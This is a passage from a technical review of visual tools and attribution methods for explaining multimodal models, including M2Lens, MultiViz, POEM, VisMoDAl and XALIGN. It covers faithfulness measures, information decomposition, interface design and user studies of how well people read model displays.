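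Lyu and colleagues tested the split against known effects by training a network on pairs of ten-number lists, where the answer depended on the sum of all the numbers plus the products of matching ones. The explanations of the additive part correlated at about 0.98 with the true separate effects, and those of the remainder at about 0.95 with the true products. LIME alone mixed the two, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.70. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works on a simple model. A second check, on real images, is weaker. The additive explanation of the image barely changed when the question changed, but this is expected because that part is averaged over questions.

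The number of model runs rises steeply with the number of modalities. For N cases, two modalities need N² runs and three need N³, so 2,000 clips with words, voice and face would need eight billion. Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of about 500 cases when the full calculation takes too much compute, but even 500 clips with three modalities would need 125 million runs.

### The test with two derivatives

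MultiViz includes EMAP and DIME, but because the averaging may not scale beyond two modalities, Liang and colleagues added a test that needs less computation. They start from a statistical definition, under which a model f has learned an interaction between two inputs x₁ and x₂ if and only if f(x₁, x₂) cannot be written as g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) for any functions g₁ and g₂.

The test takes the derivative of the output with respect to x₁, which measures how much the output changes when x₁ changes slightly. It then takes the derivative of that result with respect to x₂. If the model is additive, so that f = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), the first step removes g₂ and leaves the slope of g₁, which doesn't depend on x₂, so the second step gives zero. For f = x₁ + x₂ the answer is 0 everywhere, and for f = x₁ × x₂ it is 1. Liang and colleagues square this second-order gradient and average it over the inputs, and a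 result above zero indicates an interaction. The interaction term in the example of the words and the voice is the same calculation, except that it switches whole modalities on and off instead of changing the inputs slightly.

In the toolkit, a user picks a word in a caption, such as "birds". The software computes the gradient for that word, which is a long list of numbers, and sums them. It then takes the gradient of the sum with respect to every part of the image and highlights the parts with the largest values, which were the birds in the published example. This method doesn't need mismatched pairs or averaging over the dataset, and unlike the M2Lens labels, it identifies which word goes with which region.

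A nonzero second-order gradient shows that two inputs interact, but a zero does not rule out an interaction. Liang and colleagues state that the test finds every interaction, which is true only of smooth functions. A model that is not smooth might return 0 until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 and then rise in a straight line. Its output depends on the two inputs together, but its second-order gradient is zero everywhere except at the crease, because the graph is straight on either side. Many neural networks consist largely of such straight pieces. Adding up the list of numbers for a word can also hide an interaction, because positive and negative values can cancel.

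### Shares, and kinds of information

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives one number for how much a model relies on each modality. It adds up the absolute Shapley values of the words and of the image patches, then reports each modality's percentage of the total. Using absolute values keeps opposing words from cancelling out, as they do in the M2Lens totals, but it also means the percentages can't show conflict. With whole modalities as the players, the clip with shares of +0.85 and −0.65 would come out as 57% words, and so would one with shares of +0.85 and +0.65. *MM-SHAP* also adjusts the size of the image patches so that there are about as many patches as words, which limits the advantage of a modality cut into more pieces.

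MM-SHAP was designed to measure a model's reliance on text and images without using its accuracy, because tests based on accuracy had given contradictory results. One earlier study had found that models relied more on text than on images, and another found the opposite. Tests based on accuracy also miss cases in which a model uses the image but answers wrongly, because removing the image then doesn't lower accuracy. Of the models tested, CLIP relied on both about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image and versions of ALBEF relied more on the text.

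Another family of methods borrows from information theory. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) is an overview that puts the idea as three questions about two modalities. Can either one alone supply the answer (redundancy)? Does one of them hold a fact that the other lacks (uniqueness)? Or does the answer emerge only from seeing both (synergy)? Partial information decomposition writes the total information that two modalities carry about the output as a sum of four amounts, none of them negative:

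I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) illustrates synergy with the "exclusive or" function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Knowing one input doesn't help to guess the output, but knowing both determines it, so all the information is synergy.

The information in X₁ alone must equal R + U₁, and the information in X₂ alone must equal R + U₂. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out that, together with the equation for the total information, this gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers need another rule to solve them. The usual rule considers every possible way of pairing the modalities that preserves each one's own relation to the output, and finds the pairing that carries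 the least information about the output. Synergy is the amount by which the information in the real data exceeds that minimum.

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied this to 26 openly available models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each model on the full question, then with the image replaced by random noise, then with the text replaced. Redundancy and information unique to the image were small throughout. Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture. It was markedly lower on a second test for such errors and on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions. On those two sets, the models drew more on the text alone and their accuracy was typically 20 to 30% lower.

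Such figures are better for comparing models or datasets than for displaying one clip. They have no sign, so they can't show whether a voice raised or lowered a score. They also cover only two modalities because, as *SynCo* (2026) notes, nobody has worked out how to decompose interactions among more. Using them for a model of words, voice and face would require merging two of the modalities first.

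Synergy also differs from the interaction that EMAP measures. A model that adds two independent coin flips, each worth 0 or 1, is perfectly additive, so EMAP would find no interaction. Together the flips carry 1.5 bits of information about the sum, but each alone carries 0.5, so at least half a bit is synergy. Displays labeled "synergy" and "interaction" can therefore show different results for the same model and both be correct.

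Amit and colleagues turn the decomposition into percentages by dividing each modality's unique information by the total unique information. This formula leaves out synergy, although they present the score as capturing interactions. For "exclusive or", where both modalities matter equally and neither has any unique information, the formula divides zero by zero.

*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) returns to adding up contributions, this time in models that caption videos with sound. Its method, MALT, takes the raw score the model gave to each word it wrote and traces it back through the network to the video, the audio, the prompt and the words already written. In one video, a man is on screen and a baby cries out of view. The video contributed more than the audio to the word "man", while the audio contributed more to "baby". Across nine models,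 the audio contributed relatively more to words for a sound, such as "crying", than to words for its source.

The parts add up to the word's score with an average error of 0.11%. But where two signals multiply inside the network, MALT gives half of the product to each, as the Shapley formula does, so the interaction is again divided among the shares and not shown separately. The words already written may also carry information from the sound, which MALT credits to the text.

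### Can an analyst trust the numbers?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes. It isn't enough for the contributions to add up to the prediction, since +10 and −9.8 also add up to +0.2. Cascone and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also replaced the sound with silence and the video with black frames. The resulting changes in word scores largely agreed with the contributions MALT had calculated, but the models partly compensated for a missing source with others.

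Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three common ones in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Infidelity measures the error in using the attributions to predict how the output changes when the input is altered. Sufficiency measures how far the model's confidence falls when only the features that the explanation marks as important are kept. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

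Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when modalities are redundant. Suppose a model is equally confident with the words alone, the voice alone, and both, and an explanation marks only the words as important. Keeping only the words doesn't lower the model's confidence, so the explanation scores perfectly on sufficiency. Removing the words doesn't lower it either, so the explanation scores zero on comprehensiveness.

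Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what the explanation is for, which seems true of M2Lens too. The engineer who hoped to run a model on cheap devices would need to know whether the remaining modalities are sufficient. An analyst who suspects that the model misuses pitch needs to know how changing the pitch affects the score, which is closer to what infidelity measures.

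Attribution methods also disagree with each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. Nineteen counted a difference in sign as a disagreement. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists chose between conflicting explanations, and in 86% of responses they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so better engineering won't eliminate the disagreement. The XALIGN system shows users these disagreements, while M2Lens shows attributions from SHAP alone.

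Disagreement about signs matters most for M2Lens, which uses them to distinguish conflict from complement. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a test that altered each of 116 features inside a language model and compared the real effect with the SHAP attribution. The importance SHAP assigned to a feature correlated modestly with the size of the real effect, at 0.26 to 0.28. For the direction of the effect, the correlation in the simpler of two set-ups was −0.05, which is no better than chance, although a different method reached 0.41 there. The test didn't cover features such as pitch or facial movement, so it doesn't show that the signs in M2Lens are wrong, but it does show that a SHAP value can roughly indicate how much a feature matters without indicating the direction of its effect.

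Researchers can also run a sanity check by scrambling the parameters a model learned in training and explaining the scrambled model. If the explanation looks much the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey list failures of such checks among the known faults of attribution methods.

Human approval is a poor substitute for these tests. Lyu and colleagues asked five people with some background in machine learning to decide whether text, image or their interaction had driven each of 52 answers. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 out of 5 with LIME's explanations to 3.77 with DIME's, and a measure of agreement among them rose from 0.18 to 0.57. But people can confidently agree on a wrong answer when an explanation misleads them, and the study had no independent record of what had driven each answer. Wang and colleagues chose SHAP partly because, they say, it matches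 human intuition, but that is a questionable reason to choose a tool meant to reveal where a model departs from intuition.

A display based on these calculations has all the same weaknesses, and they tend to be harder to see. Each modality's total in M2Lens is the sum of many estimated values, so when the total is close to zero, a small error can reverse its sign and change the clip's label. In the overview, that clip looks the same as one far from any threshold. It would help to draw borderline clips in a paler colour and to state what the software used in place of missing features.

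Altering the input would show whether an attribution is right, which such changes would not. The expert who found that pitch lowered EF-LSTM's scores suggested removing it from the model, but the paper reports no attempt to do so. Raising and lowering the pitch values in a few hundred clips and rerunning the model would have directly tested the sign of pitch's attribution, probably in less than the 25 minutes that SHAP took.

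## How does the interface let a person see these combinations?

M2Lens presents its results in four linked views. A user typically starts with all the clips, narrows them to a group and then watches one video. MultiViz starts with a single case, which the user follows into the network's internal features. M2Lens is better for finding cases worth examining, while MultiViz is better for examining them.

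### From the whole dataset to one video

The Summary View of M2Lens is a tree with three layers. The first shows the whole dataset, the second shows the groups labelled dominance, complement, conflict and "others", and the third shows the role of words, voice and face in each group. A user can see which modality influences the model most (voice, for EF-LSTM) and roughly how the model's errors are distributed.

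The model receives voice as 74 measurements, so knowing only that voice matters is not enough to fix the model. The Template View in M2Lens breaks each modality into parts that people have names for. It groups words by part of speech, voice measurements by the voice quality they describe, and facial movements by part of the face. It then lists templates, which are sets of features that often occur together and influence the predictions.

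Twenty features can form more than a million different sets, so counting each set separately would be slow. M2Lens uses a frequent-pattern tree, or FP-tree, instead. Take five invented clips:

| Clip | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | adjective, high pitch, smile |
| 2 | adjective, high pitch |
| 3 | adjective, smile |
| 4 | adjective, high pitch, smile |
| 5 | high pitch |

Suppose a set of features is frequent if it occurs in at least three clips. The software first counts each feature, and all three are frequent. It then puts every clip's features in the same order, from most to least common, and stores the clips as paths in a tree. Clips 1, 2 and 4 all begin with "adjective, high pitch", so they share one path with a count of three. The counts on the paths give two frequent pairs, adjective with high pitch and adjective with smile. High pitch and smile occur together in only two clips, so the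 software drops that pair and doesn't need to check the set of all three features.

Templates are much easier to read than raw measurements, but grouping can hide important features. For example, "excellent" and "terrible" are both adjectives, but a good sentiment model should treat them in opposite ways. The average attribution for adjectives could therefore be near zero, and a user would have to look at individual words to see that the model relies on them.

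The Projection View shows cases as points on a map. A method called t-SNE places cases with similar features close together, and a heatmap marks the areas where the model's errors are large, so a user can look for what the cases in those areas have in common. Glyphs summarise the face and voice features. A drawn face needs little explanation, but users have to learn what the parts of the audio glyph mean because a voice has no natural picture. They also need to know that a wide gap between two clusters doesn't mean the clusters are very different, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

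The Instance View lists individual clips with their attributions and plays the video. In the clip about the excellent film, pitch's negative attribution looks like a mistake only after the user hears the speaker's voice.

### Why M2Lens dropped the Sankey diagram and POEM brought it back

The first version of M2Lens's Summary View was a Sankey diagram, which shows quantities as bands that flow from one stage to the next, with wider bands for larger amounts. An expert objected that its groups didn't show which modalities dominated. A band's width can show only one value, and M2Lens was already using it for the group's importance, so the designers replaced the bands with a tree that had room for charts.

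Three of them returned to the Sankey diagram in a later system. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *POEM*, built a tool for people who write prompts for large language models that judge video clips. They tried it with LLaVA and GPT-4V, both since superseded. The models received still frames and a transcript, and answered in prose with a reason and a verdict. POEM sorts the clips by comparing three verdicts, one based on the frames alone, one on the words alone and one on both. If the first two are close, the label is complement, and otherwise it is conflict. The verdict from both then splits each label in two, as these invented cases show:

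| Label | Frames alone | Words alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement-redundant | positive | positive | positive |
| Complement-distinct | positive | positive | negative |
| Conflict-dominant | positive | negative | positive |
| Conflict-distinct | positive | negative | neutral |

(The printed formula for the last row requires the joint verdict to be close to both of the others. This contradicts the label and the description in words, which the table follows.)

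"Complement" here means that two separate runs of the model agree, whereas in M2Lens it means that at least two modalities push one prediction in the same direction. The second row has no counterpart in M2Lens and is arguably the most interesting of the four, because the model reaches a verdict from both sources together that it does not reach from either one alone.

The first layer of POEM's diagram contains all the clips, the second divides them into complement and conflict, and the third divides them into the four finer types. Each layer consists of barcode charts, which are rows of thin coloured lines showing the predicted class and the errors. The third layer has two more barcodes, for the predictions from the frames alone and from the words alone. If the barcode for the frames matches the colours of the final predictions and the one for the words doesn't, the frames dominated the final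 predictions. The barcodes answer the objection to M2Lens's early version because they show information that the bands can't. Hovering over a band highlights the same clips in all three layers, and brushing across a barcode brings up the matching patterns and clips in the displays beside it.

The added detail made the diagram harder to learn. He and colleagues report that all five experts found the design easy to learn, but that two needed time to understand the Sankey diagram, though they thought its complexity was justified. The designers expect clutter when a task has many classes or a model has more modalities. For three modalities, they suggest comparing pairs. Words, voice and face would then need three diagrams, none of which would show an effect that depends on all three modalities together. The designers did not test the diagram against the M2Lens tree, so it is unclear which one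 people read more accurately.

### Inside the network with MultiViz

M2Lens and POEM relate a model's inputs to its outputs. MultiViz also covers the stage in between. A neural network calculates its answer from a list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. Liang and colleagues call each of these numbers a feature too, although it isn't a measured property. One feature might be high whenever an image contains sports equipment, but someone has to work out what it responds to before naming it.

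The overview page covers a single case. A panel on the left shows the input, such as an image and a question, with the model's answer and the correct one. The middle highlights the parts of the input that mattered by themselves and the parts that interacted. On the right, a small graph connects the answer to the five internal features with the largest weights and shows each weight as a number on its line. If the model was wrong, the graph also includes the correct answer, and clicking either answer shows its highlights.

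Clicking on a feature in the graph opens its page. The top half shows the same case again, but highlights the parts of the image and question that made the feature's value high instead of those that influenced the answer. The bottom half shows other cases from the dataset where the feature's value was highest, also with highlights. The user compares the cases and guesses what the feature stands for.

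The highlights help a person choose between guesses about what a feature represents when all of them fit the images. In one published example, the images show people playing sport outdoors, and the highlighted areas are people holding sports equipment. If the ground had been highlighted instead, "outdoor ground" would have been a better name for the feature. In another example, the highlighted words "counter", "countertop" and "wall" and the matching parts of the images suggest that the feature responds to questions about what things are made of. Without the highlights, a person could equally have taken it to represent household objects or any question beginning with "what".

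The weights in the graph come from a sparse linear model, which predicts the answer as a weighted sum of the internal features and sets most of the weights to zero:

β̂ = argmin_β [ (1/2N) ‖M_z β − y‖² + λ₁ ‖β‖₁ + λ₂ ‖β‖² ]

M_z is a table with one row for each of the N cases and one column for each internal feature, β is the list of weights, and y holds the outcomes to predict. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero, and the third discourages very large ones. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these two penalties. Raising λ₁ leaves fewer features to look at but usually lowers accuracy.

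This model is a substitute for the network's last step. Liang and colleagues define y as the label in the dataset, so the weights are fitted to those labels and may differ from the weights the network uses. The graph also leaves out every feature after the fifth, so the numbers on its lines may not add up to the score. Printing how often the substitute and the network agree would help users judge how far to trust the graph.

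The pages can also mislead by omission. The page for a model that predicts deaths in hospital from hourly measurements and a table of patient details shows only what each modality contributes. Liang and colleagues omitted the interactions because every second-order gradient was zero. But a zero gradient doesn't rule out an interaction, so the missing panel is weak evidence that the two sources don't interact in the model.

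*ConceptViz* (2025) applies a similar idea to large language models. It displays features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The user identifies a feature, interprets it and then validates the interpretation. MultiViz has no separate validation step, which can matter because a name that fits a few striking examples may not fit the rest.

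### Overview before detail

These systems share several design principles, and each has a drawback. The oldest is Shneiderman's advice to begin with an overview, because there is too much to look at. The experts who advised He and colleagues said they usually check a model's overall score and then read cases picked at random. Random reading seldom reveals a fault that affects one clip in fifty, but a display that sorts the clips first might.

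*VisMoDAl* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows the principle closely. It examines how an image-captioning model copes with corrupted images. The system covers 16 types of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity, giving 80 corrupted versions of the dataset. Six line charts show how standard measures of caption quality change as severity increases. Clicking on a level opens paired bars that compare the model's performance on corrupted and original images for specific tasks, such as recognising objects, colours, counts and sizes. The user can then move from a task to a map of cases, and from the map to the images.

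Starting from the overview works only if the problem is visible there. If a kind of damage makes the colours in captions wrong but hardly changes their overall quality, the line charts stay nearly flat and the user has no reason to click. M2Lens has the same weakness, because a user who sees nothing odd in the Summary View may never reach the clips that M2Lens's thresholds mislabelled. Designers can reduce this risk by letting people start from any view, which is one reason to link the views.

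MultiViz has no overview of a dataset, so users have to know which case to open. Someone with 20,000 cases and no idea which to examine would first need another tool to find one. This problem didn't arise in the tests because the researchers picked the cases for the participants.

### Units that people can name

M2Lens uses units that its designers chose in advance, and the parts of speech and of the face are the same for every model. Later systems derive the units from the data. POEM uses software to split each of the model's written reasons into pieces of evidence, such as "serious expression", and to group pieces with similar meanings. Each group takes the name of the piece nearest its centre. The group "didn't like", for example, includes "arduous", "boring" and "hate". POEM then looks for names that often occur together, as M2Lens does with templates.

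VisMoDAl uses a language model to break captions into objects, their attributes and the relations between them. "Two gray cars on a winding street" would yield items such as a car, the colour gray, the number two and a winding street. The software compares this list with one from captions written by people, which can leave things out. One reference caption described a street with light traffic without mentioning a car, so a model that correctly reported a car would have been marked wrong. VisMoDAl therefore uses a third model, CLIP, to measure how closely the picture matches "a photo of a car", and accepts the car if the similarity score is above 0.25.

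Names derived in this way fit the data better than a fixed list, but they rely on additional models. VisMoDAl's error rate for colour, for example, depends on a parser, a list of synonyms and CLIP's threshold, any of which can be wrong. POEM also uses a language model's written reasons, which may not match the calculation behind its answers. A user who clicks on "smile" sees how often the model mentioned smiles, which is weaker evidence that smiles affected its answers than a test that removes them. Users can expand a group in POEM and read the phrases inside it, so a badly named group is easy to spot. M2Lens's fixed categories don't have the problem of badly named groups, but they can't adapt to a topic where parts of speech matter little.

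### One meaning for each colour

POEM uses the same colour for each class throughout the interface. In the sentiment example, blue means negative and red means positive in the barcodes, bar charts, word clouds, highlighted phrases and the columns for the predicted and correct labels. Someone who sees a blue phrase, a red phrase and a red prediction in one row can tell that the prediction agrees with the red phrase without reading the text.

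Because colour shows the class, it can't easily show anything else, so POEM needs a second barcode for errors. Each extra class also needs another colour that people can tell from the rest. This is manageable with the five classes in POEM's second dataset, but it would not be with fifty.

VisMoDAl, unlike POEM, gives colour a different meaning in each panel. On the map it identifies a cluster, on the word tags it shows how often a word occurs in the reference captions, and on another chart it separates damaged images from originals. Each choice makes sense in its own panel, because people use the levels to answer different questions, and 80 combinations of damage and severity couldn't each have their own colour anyway. But users have to relearn the colours in each panel. I expect a single scheme would work better for a system that covers one task with a few classes, as M2Lens does.

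### Back to the recording

All of these systems let the user return to the original data. POEM shows a clip's frames and transcript beside the model's reasons and plays the video. VisMoDAl shows the corrupted image next to the original and draws lines from the words of each caption to the matching words in the reference captions. One POEM user said that, because models sometimes make things up, being able to check single cases "significantly increased my trust for the system", although that trust is reasonable only if users do check.

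The CMU-MOSEI clips last nearly 66 hours in total, so a user will watch a few dozen at most. Which clips they watch depends on the other views.

The recording also contains information that the model never received. POEM's models got frames and a transcript but no sound, so a user who plays the clip may hear sarcasm in the speaker's voice and wrongly blame the model for missing it. The problem is milder in M2Lens, whose models received measurements of the voice and face but not the film itself. A display could avoid this confusion by showing what the model received next to the recording, such as a muted clip for POEM.

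### Worst cases first

Shneiderman's principles cover finding things in data but not judging whether a model got them right. In their survey of 143 papers, Wang and colleagues sorted the stated requirements into six tasks: presenting, exploring, assessing, comparing, generating and improving data. They note that older lists, which include operations such as zooming and filtering, leave out assessment and improvement. Sorting by error is the simplest way to support assessment. POEM lets users sort its table of patterns by error rate. One user did this and found clips where a smile outweighed openly negative words.

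Error rates are unreliable for small groups. A pattern with three errors in four clips ranks above one with 60 errors in 200, though the second is far more likely to be a real fault. POEM therefore lists the number of clips in each pattern and lets users filter on it. Sorting by error also moves cases that a model gets right for the wrong reason down the list. LLaVA-Med-7B always answers Yes, so X-rays that show the finding would never appear among its errors. On CMU-MOSEI, an error is a disagreement with a few crowd workers, so some of the worst cases will be due to bad labels.

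VisMoDAl builds the errors into its map instead. It places two cases by this distance:

distance = (1 − α) × (image distance + caption distance) / 2 + α × error distance

The error distance is small when the two captions depart from their reference captions in the same direction, regardless of how far, so a slightly wrong caption and a badly wrong one can count as the same mistake. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so nine tenths of the combined distance depends on what the pictures and captions are about, and clusters on the map are mostly groups of similar content. To tell whether a cluster is a problem, users need the error rates, which appear when they hover over a point. M2Lens's heatmap is easier to interpret because it shows similarity by position and error by shading.

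### The effort of learning it all

Each principle adds something to the screen, and Liang and colleagues warn that, beyond a certain point, more information probably doesn't help and may overwhelm the user. For questions about images, they showed three similar cases for each of the five internal features, so a person who opened everything would look at 15 more pictures, each with its question, to understand one answer. MultiViz can also display earlier layers of a network, but they caution that the number of images grows steeply with each added layer.

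Still, people used the extra pages. Participants in three groups of three, all with at least basic knowledge of machine learning, each judged 20 image questions and said which page had helped more. The group whose feature pages showed only the case itself preferred them 31.7% of the time. This rose to 61.7% in the group that also saw similar cases and 80.0% in the group that saw both similar cases and the weights. Extra detail seems worth including when it adds a new kind of evidence.

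Participants also said they felt more confident when several displays pointed to the same answer. That confidence is partly misplaced, because the displays for these questions all used LIME or DIME, which is built on LIME. A fault in LIME could affect every display, and they would still agree.

An interface can show less at first if it can compute explanations quickly on request. The second-order gradient takes two or three seconds, and in one experiment participants could request it for any word they chose. DIME can require up to 10,000 runs of the model, so its results have to be computed in advance.

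Another way to reduce the effort is to explain the display to the user. POEM's testers asked for step-by-step guidance while they explored. *VizPilot* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to generate such guidance for displays that combine several charts. Its instructions to the model require each step to explain one idea about one component. The model may read the program code for user actions only to work out what clicking, hovering or brushing does, and it must drop any explanation that it can't trace to a component.

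These rules should keep the guide from inventing features, but they also limit it to what is on the screen. A guide to the Summary View could explain that wider strips mean more clips and that clicking selects them. It would have no basis for warning that a clip labelled "complement" can include one modality that opposes the other two, because the chart doesn't show the labelling rule used in the calculation. M2Lens's designers would have to write that explanation.

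## Can experts without machine-learning training read these displays?

To read a display of a model, a person has to know what the marks mean and what the software calculated before drawing them. A legend can explain the marks, for example that a wider strip stands for more clips. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Literacy*, call the second kind of knowledge model literacy. It covers how the analysis model inside a system works and how to interpret its output. They tested it separately from the ability to read a chart, which few studies of visual analytics systems do.

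### Reading the plot but not the model

Xia and colleagues recruited 47 university students aged 18 to 25 from computer science, business, biomedical subjects and related fields. They excluded three who answered implausibly fast or slowly, leaving 44. The questions used the public UCI Wine dataset, which has 13 measurements for each of 178 wines. Every picture was an ordinary scatterplot with one dot per wine.

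One of two methods placed the dots by condensing several measurements into two coordinates. In principal component analysis (PCA), each axis is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weights are called loadings. If alcohol has a large positive loading on the horizontal axis, a wine with more alcohol lies further to the right, other things being equal. The other method was t-SNE, which M2Lens uses for its map of clips, and the axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning of their own.

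| What the questions tested | Number | Correct | Average seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a scatterplot | 5 | 97.3% | 16.6 |
| How PCA works | 5 | 67.7% | 33.6 |
| Using a PCA plot | 10 | 57.7% | 67.1 |
| How t-SNE works | 5 | 71.4% | 34.6 |
| Using a t-SNE plot | 10 | 56.8% | 35.8 |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. One t-SNE question marked two wines on the map and asked whether the distance between them was above average, about average, below average or impossible to determine. It tested whether students would mistake a gap on the map for a distance in the original data. Skill with ordinary scatterplots doesn't help here, because a wide gap in those means a large difference.

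*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that trained researchers make the same mistake, commonly interpreting the distances between clusters in maps that don't preserve those distances. Many also used PCA to look for clusters, though other methods are better for that. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), some datasets give different clusters each time the software runs, while others give very stable maps of noise. So a user of M2Lens who ran t-SNE twice and got the same clusters still wouldn't know whether they were real.

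Students who knew more about a method tended to use its plots better. The correlation between knowledge and plot-use scores was 0.653 for PCA (95% confidence interval 0.442 to 0.796) and 0.450 for t-SNE (0.177 to 0.659). For each method, 36 of the 44 students did no better on the plots than on the questions about how the method works.

Xia and colleagues had predicted the stronger correlation for PCA because they consider it less intuitive. A reader of a PCA plot has to combine positions with loadings, whereas points near each other on a t-SNE map are roughly as similar as they look. The difference between the correlations was statistically significant (p = 0.027). But the students made errors as often on t-SNE plots as on PCA plots, though they spent about half as long on the t-SNE plots. Designers therefore have reason to worry about displays that feel easy to read. Students who knew more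 were not faster, and those who knew more about PCA tended to spend longer on its plots.

### How much five questions can measure

None of the participants was an established expert in any field. Computing students have probably heard more about PCA than most doctors have, so doctors might score lower. But a doctor looking at patient data might notice that a reading makes no medical sense, whereas the students had no such knowledge of wine. The study can't show which effect is larger.

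The tests of model knowledge were also short, with five questions on PCA and five on t-SNE. Xia and colleagues report KR-20, which measures from 0 to 1 how consistently people who do well on some questions in a test also do well on the others. It was 0.411 for PCA and 0.613 for t-SNE, and test designers usually want at least 0.7. In theory, the correlation between a test with a reliability of 0.411 and any other measure can't be much above 0.64, the square root of 0.411, but the study found a correlation of 0.653. Either the reliability figure is too low or the correlation is too high, which can easily happen with five questions and 44 people.

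A correlation also doesn't show that knowledge of the method caused the better answers. Careful or able students might do well on both sets of questions. The knowledge questions always came first and may have taught students something they used on the later ones. Some students were also told in advance to review PCA and t-SNE. Accounting for this notice hardly changed the correlations (0.658 and 0.436), but nobody recorded how much each student studied. Teaching the method to a randomly chosen half of the participants would avoid most of these problems.

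The drop from 97% to 57% doesn't depend on the correlations, though it may be partly because the later questions were harder. Question difficulty probably also explains why *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports the opposite result. It tested 18 computing undergraduates on a system that explains how language models work internally, with three multiple-choice questions per page. Students with expert knowledge got everything right, those with intermediate knowledge got 98%, and novices came close. With nearly everyone answering correctly, the test couldn't detect a difference in literacy. The students rated the heatmap of feature attributions lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5.

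### Rules and attributions in one picture

Reading a display can require more than one kind of model literacy at once. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) is designed to show where several explanations of the same model disagree. The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote. Each tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and every path through it is a rule, such as "if the loan is long and the savings are small, predict a bad risk". XALIGN extracts these rules and counts how many use each range of each feature.

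The display is a grid with one row per feature and one column per range of values. A cell's colour shows the average attribution of the cases in that range, with red for attribution towards the chosen class and blue for attribution away from it. The square on top of a cell is larger when more rules use that range, and a grey bar shows how many rules involve the feature. The user sees three such grids side by side, one for each of the attribution methods LIME, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP. The last two are versions of SHAP. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees, while KernelSHAP relies on sampling.

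Kathirgamanathan and colleagues first tried XALIGN on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants described by 20 attributes. Their forest of 200 trees classified 75.67% of 300 test applicants correctly, a modest result since seven in ten applicants in the dataset are good risks. All three attribution methods linked savings below 100 marks to bad credit, and many rules used that category. They also broadly agreed about long loans and large amounts. For "other installment plans", the attribution methods agreed with one another but the rules linked it to the opposite outcome, so an analyst who saw only the attributions would have had no reason to doubt them.

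In the second case, the researchers compared the amount of ice in clouds in ICON, a weather and climate model, with Cloudnet observations from August to December 2020, up to a height of 12 kilometres. They grouped the readings into 2,148 events and trained a forest of 100 trees to predict whether ice appeared in both sources, only in ICON or only in the observations. Here the attribution methods agreed well. Events with ice in both sources were associated with high cloud cover, and events with ice only in ICON were associated with lower temperatures and taller clouds.

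The squares were harder to interpret. The minimum height of an event appeared in many rules for all three classes, but its cells were mostly pale, meaning that it had little average effect on the prediction. The size of a square shows how often the forest uses a range of values. A condition near the bottom of a tree may affect only a few events, but it counts as much towards the size as a condition at the top that affects hundreds. A person who doesn't know how decision trees work is likely to mistake a large square for a strong effect.

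Three experts tried the system in separate sessions, thinking aloud. Two were visualisation experts who knew feature attribution well, and the third was a specialist in meteorological data who regularly worked with ICON but knew less about explanation methods. Each learned to read the display using the loan data, then answered questions about the weather data. All three found it easy to see which features mattered and strongly agreed that they would use the display on other datasets. But the meteorology specialist found it harder than the other two to connect the rules with the attributions.

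One expert agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction" and two were unsure. At least one of the unsure experts must have been a visualisation expert, so lack of training can't be the whole explanation. XALIGN's display is partly responsible. Its colours are averages over many events, so they can't fully explain the prediction for any single event, and it doesn't show feature interactions, which the participants wanted to see. The study also included only one meteorologist, so it can't separate the effect of training from that person's habits. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues conclude that XALIGN currently suits people who already have a basic understanding of attributions and rules.

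### Choosing the better model, perhaps for the wrong reason

In *VMS*, He, Raj and colleagues (2024) asked a larger group, 16 people from the medical field, to compare four models that predict how long a patient will stay in intensive care. The models were a decision tree, a random forest and two kinds of neural network for sequences (LSTM and GRU). The data had 14 measures, such as blood pressure and responsiveness, for each of a patient's first 24 hours, making 336 features. VMS draws them as a grid with a row for each measure and a column for each hour. A red cell means the value was above the average of the patients in the data, a blue cell means it was below, and two small bars show how much each of two models relied on it.

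These participants were close to what designers mean by domain experts, though most were early in their careers. They rated their familiarity with machine learning at a median of 2 out of 5, and 11 of them didn't use it at work. The experimenter gave them a lot of help, teaching them some machine learning beforehand, taking them through a 19-step tutorial, and answering questions during the tasks.

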